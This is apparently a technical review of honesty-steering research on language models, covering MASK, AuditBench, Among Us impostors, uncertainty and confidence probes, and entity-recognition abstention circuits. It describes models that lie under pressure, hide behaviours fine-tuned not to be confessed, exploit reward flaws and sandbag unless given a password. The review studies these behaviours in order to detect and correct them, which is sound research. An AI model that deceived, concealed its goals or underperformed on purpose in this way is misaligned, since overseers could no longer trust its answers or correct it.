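The large difference between steering the whole text and steering only the reply suggests another explanation for the gains. Herbster and colleagues think that steering the system prompt's tokens weakens the instruction to deflect before the model starts writing. If so, much of the effect would come from making the model less responsive to that instruction. This fits how they built the direction, because its two sets of training replies also differ in whether the model had the instruction.

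### What MASK and the other tests add

Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK, Ren and colleagues' benchmark of lying under pressure, rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering, 77.1% with uniform steering and 75.5% with mirror steering.

MASK counts evasions separately from lies, so the effect of evasive answers depends on which figure is reported. When a lie becomes "I'd rather not comment", the share of replies that aren't lies goes up, but the share that are honest does not. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the fraction of honest answers, which, read literally, excludes evasions. Only a breakdown into honest, evasive and lying replies, before and after steering, would show how much evasion contributed to the gains. The gains were largest for facts that the model knew or that the prompt supplied, and smaller for questions about statistics, as one would expect if steering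 led the model to give answers it already had.

Evasive answers are less likely to improve results on AuditBench. Each model in it has a hidden behaviour and has been fine-tuned not to confess it, and an AI agent investigator has to identify that behaviour. The investigator succeeded in about 42–44% of cases without steering and 83–91% with target or mirror steering. Vaguer answers alone would give the investigator little useful information, so this increase is the best evidence in the paper that the direction does more than add doubt.

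Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to the other players, called crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute this to honesty because, they report, neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But in the same paper, target steering for honesty lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the increase to 95% may come from impostors playing worse. The attribution is much safer for mirror steering, which lowered the score by about 3 points.

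### Ordinary text on the "dishonest" side

Llama loses ability under target steering because ordinary text, such as answers to exam questions and everyday requests, falls near or below the honesty boundary. Target steering therefore treats harmless tokens as dishonest and moves them a long way.

In an example with invented numbers, the boundary is at 0 and honest replies average 1 along the direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chosen target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average, which is 4.6 on this scale, so a neutral token at −0.1 would move by 4.7. Mirror steering at its chosen strength adds eight times the distance to the boundary, so it would move the same token by 0.8.

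This fits the results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares steered with unsteered answers to everyday requests and a win rate of 0.5 means equal quality. Herbster and colleagues found win rates of about 0.09 for both uniform and target steering, and 0.42 for mirror steering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the unsteered model scored 82.2%, mirror steering 78.9% and target steering 65.8%. The 16-point drop under target steering looks more like damage to the answers than a change of tone.

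The classifier was trained only on confessions and cover-ups, so its training data doesn't determine where an honest answer to a chemistry question should fall. When such an answer falls on the dishonest side, that is no evidence that Llama is lying about chemistry. It does suggest that the direction partly represents something specific to confessions, such as disclosing a fault, apologising, or speaking tentatively. The position of ordinary text also differs between models, since target steering preserved Qwen's abilities.

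MMLU could supply known questions for the selective-hedging test. If mirror steering made Llama hedge on questions it still answers correctly, the direction would contain a general tone of doubt. If Llama hedged mainly on questions it gets wrong, that explanation would be less likely.

### Anthropic's comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering looked much weaker in Anthropic's tests on its own Claude models, where it helped but did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used five settings in which a model lies or conceals something, and they allowed no labelled examples from those settings. Fine-tuning on unrelated honest replies raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%.

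Their vector came from a single pair of texts. Both contained a harmful system prompt and a question about whether the assistant had harmful goals, followed by a confession in one and a denial in the other. The vector was the difference between the two texts' last-token activations in a middle layer. With only one pair, other differences between the texts don't average out, so the vector also includes agreement versus disagreement and any difference in how certain the replies sound.

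The way Wang and colleagues measured honesty varied by setting, and so did the chance that an evasive reply would pass.

| Setting | What the model conceals | What counts as honest | Could evasion pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact, because of the role it has to play | The reply contains no false statement | Yes |
| Secret side constraint | An encoded instruction that it can read and follow | The reply contains no false statement | A refusal to discuss it could, but a false claim not to know of it should fail |
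| Auditing game | A tendency to exploit flaws in its training reward | The reply reveals the tendency | No |
| Harm pressure | The right answer, when the user seems to intend harm | Accuracy stays close to its level on a neutral version | No, because the reply has to be the letter of an option |
| Password lock | Its ability at mathematics, unless the prompt contains a password | Accuracy stays close to its level with the password | No |

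Evasion could therefore have contributed to the average in two of the settings, but the model could improve in the other three only by giving the withheld answer. Harm pressure and password lock also include a step that a selective-hedging test needs, which is sorting questions by whether the model knows the answer. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question under neutral conditions and treated the question as known if at least 75% of them were correct.

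They also tested steered models as lie detectors by asking them whether transcripts contained false statements. The average AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.82 for the same models without steering. A uniform shift toward doubt wouldn't cause this drop, because AUROC depends only on how the transcripts rank against each other. Steering may have damaged the models' judgement or pushed nearly every score to the same extreme, leaving little difference between transcripts. A vector built from one confession could plausibly have the second effect by making the model admit to falsehoods everywhere.

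Herbster and colleagues attribute their better results mainly to better training data and a careful choice of layer. On MASK they cut the dishonesty rate by about 60%, compared with the 15% they calculate for Wang and colleagues. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different models and different parts of the benchmark. Still, averaging over 50 varied scenarios should remove many of the accidental differences that a single pair leaves in, though it would not remove a difference in hedging that runs through all 50.

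### Why a steering effect does not identify a concept

Suppose a steering vector adds *a* units of honesty and *b* units of certainty, and a researcher measures only how much it increases the model's preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney". If the model already leans towards Canberra, both properties might strengthen that preference, so let the increase be *a* + *b*. Then a vector of pure honesty (2, 0), an equal mixture (1, 1) and a vector of pure certainty (0, 2) all increase the preference by 2, so this measurement can't distinguish them.

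Suppose the researcher also counts hedges, and each unit of certainty removes one hedge per answer. The three vectors then remove zero, one and two hedges per answer. Counting hedges therefore distinguishes vectors that the first measurement could not, which is the practical reason to do it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that some ambiguity would remain however many outputs a researcher measured. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activations changes the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. Adding αv to the activations changes the logits by approximately αJv. If some vector n has no effect on them, so that Jn = 0, then

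J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and steering with v + n gives the same result as steering with v. Any multiple of n would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and behaviour alone can't show which of them the model uses to represent honesty.

This argument relies on a linear approximation, which is reasonable for small pushes but doubtful for large ones such as target steering's. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so n would need to have no effect on any of them. Since n changes no output, it can't add hedges, so the proof doesn't cover a certainty component that makes a model hedge. Researchers can detect such a component by looking for the hedges. The proof is a stronger objection to the claim that v *is* the model's honesty representation than to the claim that v makes the model more honest.

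Venkatesh and Kurapath tested difference-in-means vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the truthfulness vector changed measured truthfulness by only about 0.09 standard deviations on each model. But the random vector had length 1, so if the steering vector was much longer, the combined vector was nearly the same as the original. The truthfulness measure was also weak because it came from a general-purpose text classifier, which can't check an answer against the facts and may respond to how truthful the text sounds. In another test, the difference for truthfulness reached about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noise in the classifier.

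They also compared logits after adding a random vector perpendicular to the truthfulness vector, v, and of the same length. On Qwen, v moved the logits by a distance of 113, and the added vector moved them by another 118, so it had a substantial effect. The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone predicts this. If v has length 1, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activations by 1. Replacing v with a random vector moves them by about √2, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The expected ratio is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the model responds equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence that Llama is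 less sensitive to the added vectors.

These problems don't undermine the reasoning about steering effects, but the experiments don't establish that very different vectors are interchangeable in practice. In the TruthfulQA work, a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers only from 31.6% to 32.3%, while the difference in means raised it to 45.1%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that adding random noise to Claude's activations generally did not increase honesty, although it helped with the password-locked model. These controls show that random disturbance is generally not enough to make a model more honest. A more demanding control would use a direction for expressed uncertainty, like the one Ji and colleagues found, at a matched strength. If that direction raised an honesty score about as much as the honesty direction did, the score would not be evidence that either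 direction represents honesty.

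## Directions for expressed and internal uncertainty

If an honesty direction partly represents doubt, it should overlap with a direction for doubt from the same model. Researchers have extracted candidate directions for how doubtful an answer will sound, how much confidence a model states, and whether its answer will be correct. These directions mostly differ from one another, so an honesty direction could overlap with one but not the others.

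### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of internal uncertainty is semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" go together.

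Of the twenty answers about England's 29th largest city, twelve were Bournemouth, five Norwich and three Reading. The shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.94. Twenty answers with the same meaning would give 0, and an even three-way split would give 1.10. Without grouping by meaning, twenty differently worded answers would give 3.00 even if they all named Bournemouth.

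Semantic entropy is 0 for a model that always declines to answer. It can also be too high, and Ji and colleagues point out that answers that agree on the main point may add different details and end up in different groups.

### A direction for doubtful wording

To find a direction for expressed uncertainty, Ji and colleagues told each model to answer questions in one sentence and to hedge if it was unsure. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then scored how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. Under the scoring instructions, an answer beginning "I think" scored 0.8 and a refusal scored 0. The direction is the difference in means between the questions with the least decisive answers and those with the most decisive.

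These activations come from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction must therefore reflect something that predicts hedges, rather than hedges already in the text. But the two sets contain different questions, and the ones that get doubtful answers are probably harder. The difference in means may then reflect internal uncertainty, or whether the model recognises the subject, as well as a tendency to hedge.

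Ji and colleagues repeated the extraction for three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA). Within each model, the directions from the three sets were very similar from the middle layers on. Steering with a direction from TriviaQA also increased or decreased the doubt in answers to the other two sets, so the direction isn't specific to one kind of question. Qwen responded much less to steering of the same size, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the larger norms of its activation vectors, since the added vector is then smaller relative to them.

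### How far expressed doubt follows internal uncertainty

Before steering, the correlation between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy averaged only 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Mistral across the three question sets. A correlation of 0.34 means one quantity accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

Refusals make the correlation between expressed and internal uncertainty look weaker than it is. Suppose a model answers 50 questions firmly and consistently, hedges on 20 where its answers vary, and declines the other 30 every time. If we label its responses to each question as doubtful or firm and as varied or consistent, the correlation is 1 on the 70 questions it answers. Adding the 30 refusals, which sound doubtful but count as consistent, lowers it to 0.5. Llama's results fit this pattern. It refused 5% of TriviaQA questions, with a correlation of 0.59, and 43% of PopQA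 questions, with a correlation of 0.05. But Mistral refused only 15% of PopQA questions and its correlation was still only 0.15, so refusals can't fully explain the low correlations.

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to bring expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy closer together. When a detector predicted that an answer would be false, they steered the model toward doubt with a strength equal to the rescaled semantic entropy minus the expressed uncertainty, or zero if the answer already sounded doubtful enough. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table gives averages over the three question sets before and after steering.

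| Model | Correlation | Confident wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

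Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, but much of that drop came from refusals. For the smaller Llama, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points, while wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7. So about a third of the drop came from the model hedging its wrong answers, and the rest from it refusing to answer. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, which equals the 6.7-point fall in wrong answers plus a 2.1-point fall in right answers.

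A control with random vectors also suggests that part of the effect is not specific to the direction. On TriviaQA, the smaller Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random vector and to 19.0% with the real direction, so the random vector produced about three quarters of the reduction. On the other two datasets, it produced 36% and 40% of the reduction. The real direction also made the remaining wrong answers there sound clearly more doubtful, which the random vector hardly did.

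Under the strict definition of honesty, a model that hedges where it used to guess firmly has become more honest. Applying a direction for doubtful wording in the right places can therefore make a model more honest. In this experiment, Llama's average expressed uncertainty rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers and only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones. That difference came from the detector and the formula for the strength, so it does not show that the direction itself distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

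### Stated confidence and the accuracy signal

A model's stated confidence and its accuracy signal, the part of its activations that predicts whether it will answer correctly, may also overlap with honesty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares these two in open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers used one prompt that asked the model to solve a problem without mentioning confidence, and another that asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. They sampled 50 solutions per problem to measure accuracy. They trained linear probes with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict accuracy from activations on the first prompt, and stated confidence from activations on the second.

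On Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' test R² (the share of variation their predictions explain) reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. So the model's activations contain a fair amount of information about whether it will succeed, even before it begins to answer. But the cosine between the two probes was below 0.04 at every layer, which suggests that the model's stated confidence is based on different information.

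To steer stated confidence, the researchers computed a separate vector by asking each question under 11 different framings and subtracting the activations for low confidence ratings from those for high ratings. This removes the effect of question difficulty but not the effect of the framing, although the paper claims it removes the latter. One framing that asks for low ratings includes the sentence "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities", so the low-rating activations also contain a response to such instructions. Honesty directions made by telling a model to be honest or dishonest have the same weakness. The vector still controls the rating. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama's average rating was 45 without steering, and it ranged from 18 to 86 as the steering strength went from −0.75 to +0.75.

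The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also changed with the prompt. This time the researchers computed each direction as a difference in means, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26, at layer 21. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of confidence.

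There is a simpler possibility. Suppose confidence and accuracy are two properties of equal strength, each high or low equally often, with axes at right angles. If m is the correlation between them across the questions, the differences in means have a cosine of

2m / (1 + m²)

because the high-confidence set also contains more or fewer accurate answers than the low-confidence set. A correlation of +0.13 would produce a cosine of +0.26, and one of about −0.35 would produce −0.63. The change of sign could therefore mean only that, under the joint prompt, the model gave higher ratings to problems it tended to get wrong. That would still be a finding about its ratings, but it wouldn't show that the underlying axes had moved. The paper also says that it uses activations from the end of the prompt throughout, when the model has not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating.

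Regression probes are less likely to confuse correlated properties because they can use examples where the properties differ to separate them. The best evidence that stated confidence and accuracy have separate representations is a test in which researchers removed ten directions for one property and tried to predict the other. Removing the accuracy directions left probes for stated confidence with 96–99% of their R², while removing the confidence directions left probes for accuracy with 72–96%. So the two representations are largely separate, though the accuracy probes lost over a quarter of their R² at some layers.

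### Correct answers and certain answers

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an accuracy signal "confidence". The researchers trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read prewritten answers from TruthfulQA, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Semantic entropy, which the researchers tried on four of the models, scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

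The gap arises because a model that has absorbed one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions repeats it consistently, so its internal uncertainty is low even though its answer is wrong. The gap disappeared on three other datasets with more ordinary questions. The researchers asked Qwen2-7B whether a given answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", a measure known as P(True). This measure reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on those datasets, about as good as a classifier using the model's activations.

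A truth direction derived from misconceptions is therefore unlikely to represent mainly internal uncertainty, but it could still partly reflect the cautious tone of many correct answers on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation. Their probe also reached an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrases it had not seen, but this does not rule out tone, because a paraphrase of a sceptical answer is usually still sceptical.

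Steering with the probe's direction changed the models' outputs slightly. Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push away from correctness, and 52% with the strongest push toward it. Random vectors had almost no effect.

Cho and colleagues also found that the probes worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions. Reducing the accuracy signal to one vector loses some of it, so comparing one honesty vector with one accuracy vector could miss overlap in the other dimensions.

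### Confidence signals that disagree

Two papers from October 2026 measured several kinds of confidence on the same questions. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions, with hypotheses and pass criteria set in advance. Stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with either the agreement among sampled answers or a probe's prediction of that agreement. The probe's predictions matched the measured agreement moderately well in most cases.

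Stated confidence was inconsistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for it as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, well below the 0.60 the researchers had required. One reason is that 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions they had rated that highly, so the lack of variation doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A direction for stated confidence may therefore depend heavily on how the researcher asked the model to state its confidence.

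Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe for internal uncertainty on activations from the end of the question to predict whether ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. On factual questions it usually succeeded by the first or second layer, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that layer. Certain words go with obscure subjects, so an uncertainty direction from an early layer may represent mostly those words rather than knowledge of what the model can recall. At their best layers, the probes beat the word-based classifier in all 11 cases, typically by 0.04 to 0.12, so the later activations probably contain more than vocabulary.

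Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked a model's confidence over a conversation. The model answered a question, and the user then asked again, agreed, or said the answer was wrong and gave another. Tran measured the model's stated confidence, P(True), the probability of the answer's wording, and the output of a probe trained to predict whether the first answer was correct and then left unchanged.

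On Qwen2.5-7B, these measures moved in different directions. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was constant or rising, while the probability the model assigned to its wording often rose. P(True) hardly moved unless the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer, when it fell by 0.85 on average. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer.

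A true measure of accuracy shouldn't rise because a model repeats a mistake. Tran concludes that the probe tracks how persistently the model keeps its answer, which is close to commitment. The result held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training set and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold on four other models. He did no steering, so the evidence is correlational. Still, it shows how a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers can end up tracking commitment, and a probe trained on honest and dishonest answers could do the same.

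### What a low cosine means

The simplest check for a confound is to compute the cosine between an honesty direction and each of these uncertainty directions. A cosine near 1 or −1 would be evidence that the honesty direction is confounded with uncertainty. A cosine near 0 is harder to interpret, because two probes for the same property can also have a cosine near 0.

Cho and colleagues trained one correctness probe on TruthfulQA and another on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. The cosine between them was 0.08 in absolute value, close to the 0.04 that *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* treats as evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are separate. The HaluEval probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own dataset, so the low cosine was not due to a bad probe. A cosine of 0.04 between two probes therefore doesn't by itself show that they represent different things. The test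 of removing one property's directions and then trying to predict the other property is much more convincing.

Random error also lowers the cosine. Suppose each probe is the sum of a true direction of length 1 and random noise of length 3. In thousands of dimensions, two independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true directions. If two probes share the same true direction, their cosine is about

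1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

If their true directions have a cosine of 0.4, the probes themselves will have a cosine of only 0.04.

A split-half baseline can reveal this. A researcher would randomly split the honesty examples in half, train a probe on each half, and compute the cosine between the two probes, then do the same for confidence. If both baselines were 0.1, an observed cosine of 0.04 between honesty and confidence would be large. Dividing it by √(0.1 × 0.1) recovers the 0.4. If both baselines were 0.95, the correction would barely change the 0.04. The correction assumes that the probes' errors are independent, so the honesty and confidence probes should be trained on different examples.

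### Weighting the cosine by how activations vary

Another problem is that activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) estimates that its Llama-3.3-70B activations effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. The ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, including thousands that hardly affect any probe's output because the activations barely change along them.

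They use a version that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those examples, which is easier to think about.

If activations have variances of 100 and 1 in two uncorrelated dimensions, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) look nearly opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because most of the variation is in the first dimension, where they agree. The ordinary cosine is misleading in the other direction for (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1), where it is 0.83 and the weighted cosine is −0.8.

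Ying and colleagues tested how well the weighted and ordinary cosines predict whether a probe trained on one kind of truth or lying will work on another. The kinds included facts, logic, fiction, ethics and answers that flatter the user. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in the resulting AUROCs, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. All of these were truth or honesty probes, so the result doesn't show how much any of them overlaps with confidence, but the same calculation would work for that.

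The weighted cosine can also mislead, because it depends on the test data. Suppose honesty and certainty each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and one probe tracks honesty perfectly while the other does the same for certainty. If 80% of the honest examples sound sure and 80% of the dishonest ones sound unsure, the weighted cosine is 0.6, even though neither probe responds to the other property. With equal numbers of plain truths, honest doubts, confident lies and feigned ignorance, it is 0. A comparison between honesty and confidence therefore needs test data in which the two vary independently.

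Even then, a low value for two particular probes doesn't rule out a common direction. Ying and colleagues' probes for factual truth did little better than chance on flattering lies, but a single probe they trained on every kind of example worked well on all of them.

### An honesty direction and a confidence direction in one model

In *CTRLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted an honesty direction and a confidence direction from Mistral-7B. To make the model look things up only when it needed to, they steered it toward honesty and tracked its position along the confidence direction while it wrote. If the confidence score for a new piece of information fell too low, the system searched for documents and rewrote the sentence.

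For honesty, they used the recipe from *Representation Engineering* almost unchanged, with an existing set of true and false statements. For confidence, they told the model to pretend to be a confident or an unconfident person instead of an honest or dishonest one, and had GPT-4 write confident and unconfident statements.

Liu and colleagues treat honesty and confidence as two separate things to control, but their system's good performance doesn't test whether they are separate. The paper's main text doesn't report the cosine between the honesty and confidence vectors, or any other measure of overlap. The cosine would be easy to compute, since both vectors come from the same model and layers. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues extracted an honesty direction, so their results don't provide this comparison either.

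Some results in *CTRLA* bear on the question indirectly. Steering toward honesty made the model refuse more often, as expected if the direction contained some doubt. But the confidence score didn't reliably detect these refusals, so Liu and colleagues had to add a separate check for typical phrases. Their explanation is that the model is confident that it doesn't know. If so, their honesty direction isn't simply the reverse of the confidence direction, because steering along a reversed confidence direction should have lowered the score.

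The way they compute the score could hide such an effect, however. If c is the confidence direction, v the honesty direction and λ the steering strength, then at the layer where the push is applied

(h + λv) · c = h · c + λ(v · c)

The overlap v · c changes every token's score by the same amount. Liu and colleagues rescale each score using the scores of earlier tokens. If the rescaling subtracts the average of those earlier scores, it removes this constant change, so steering could make the whole answer less confident without triggering the detector. Comparing the scores before rescaling, with and without honesty steering, would show whether that happened.

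Their confidence direction comes from instructions about how to sound, but it also seems to respond to whether a question has an answer. It correctly classified 89 of 100 questions, of which 50 were answerable and 50 were not. An overlap with honesty could therefore come from how confident the model sounds or from whether the question is answerable.

If someone computed the cosine between the honesty and confidence directions, a high value would still need a control. "Honest" and "confident" are both flattering, and their opposites are unflattering, so the two directions might share a general contrast between good and bad traits. A third direction built from the same template, such as friendly against unfriendly, would provide a baseline. If honesty overlapped with confidence no more than with friendliness, the overlap would be weak evidence that the honesty direction tracks confidence in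 particular.

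## Representations of known and unknown answers

A language model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of its answer, so its activations can already reflect whether it has an answer. In a question about a basketball player, early layers combine the tokens of the player's name. Later attention heads carry facts about the player, such as a birthplace, to the position where the answer begins. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found activations at the last token of the name that indicate whether the model can recall such facts.

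An honesty direction could act on these activations. The model would then abstain more or less often without becoming any more likely to say what it believes.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

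Each direction d is called a feature and often has a recognisable meaning. Its coefficient a measures how active the feature is, and for any one token most coefficients are zero.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown subjects than on known ones, or the reverse. They kept the features whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest, which excludes a feature that only responds to obscure cities, for example.

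The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model. The unknown-subject feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men", and the known-subject feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The pattern also held for the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, so odd spellings like "Joordan" can't fully explain it. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

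Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of each model with these features and asked 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-subject feature made the 2-billion-parameter model abstain almost every time, while adding the known-subject feature made it abstain slightly less often than usual. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when steered with the known-subject feature. In another, steering with the unknown-subject feature made it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

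The added vector was about twice as long as the activations, so these results show that the features can control abstention, but not how much they usually do. Another test gives better evidence of their usual effect: when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-subject direction, abstentions fell sharply.

Steering with these features also changes what the model can recall. Some attention heads in layers 18 and 20 attend more to a name when the subject is known, and they carry facts about the subject to the answer. Adding the unknown-subject feature reduced that attention even for known subjects. A steered model that replies "I don't know" may therefore have temporarily lost access to the answer, which would make its reply honest.

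The features had less influence when Gemma was asked directly whether it was sure it knew a subject. It favoured "yes" even for unknown subjects, and steering only slightly shifted the balance between "yes" and "no".

A model can also recognise a subject without having the right answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that predicted, before the answer began, whether it would be wrong (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma, when prompted in Arabic, recognised the Eiffel Tower but confidently placed it in Dubai. Steering the recognition features worked on this false answer too.

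### A circuit that abstains by default

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, by estimating which features contributed to the first token of its reply. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise.

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Abstaining is therefore the default.
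2. The name "Michael Batkin" activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the reply begins with an apology.
4. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known subjects and known answers instead. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

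Artificially activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

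The circuit can fail when a name is only somewhat familiar to the model. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name weakly activated some of the known-answer features, which was apparently enough to suppress the model's default of abstaining, even though it couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually abstained. It abstained without this intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

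A sum with invented numbers shows how a weak signal can do this. Suppose the model abstains when the total push towards "can't answer" is above zero.

| Subject | Default | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +1 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | Correct answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | +1 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | Invented answer |
| Michael Batkin | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | Abstention |

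The known-answer signal is weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but the reply sounds just as firm because the total only has to fall below zero.

### Is recognising a subject orthogonal to abstaining?

These experiments suggest that recognising a subject at least partly controls whether a model abstains. A result from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) cites it and describes the direction for recognising a subject as orthogonal to the direction for refusing to answer about it. The measured directions were nearly but not exactly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.12 (about 83°) in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

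How the directions were built matters more than these cosines' small difference from zero. Both directions used to compute them come from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each word the model can write. The recognition direction is the average vector for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" minus the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The refusal direction is the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

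Three words appear in both directions, and they could produce the cosine on their own. Suppose that every word's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. "I" and "The" have matching signs in the two directions, so each adds 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product. "It" has opposite signs and subtracts 0.05. The directions have lengths √0.4 and √0.5, so the cosine is

0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

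which is almost exactly what Galeone and colleagues measured in Gemma. They used the same word lists for every model, which may also be why the cosine varied so little. The 0.12 therefore says very little about how the model represents recognition.

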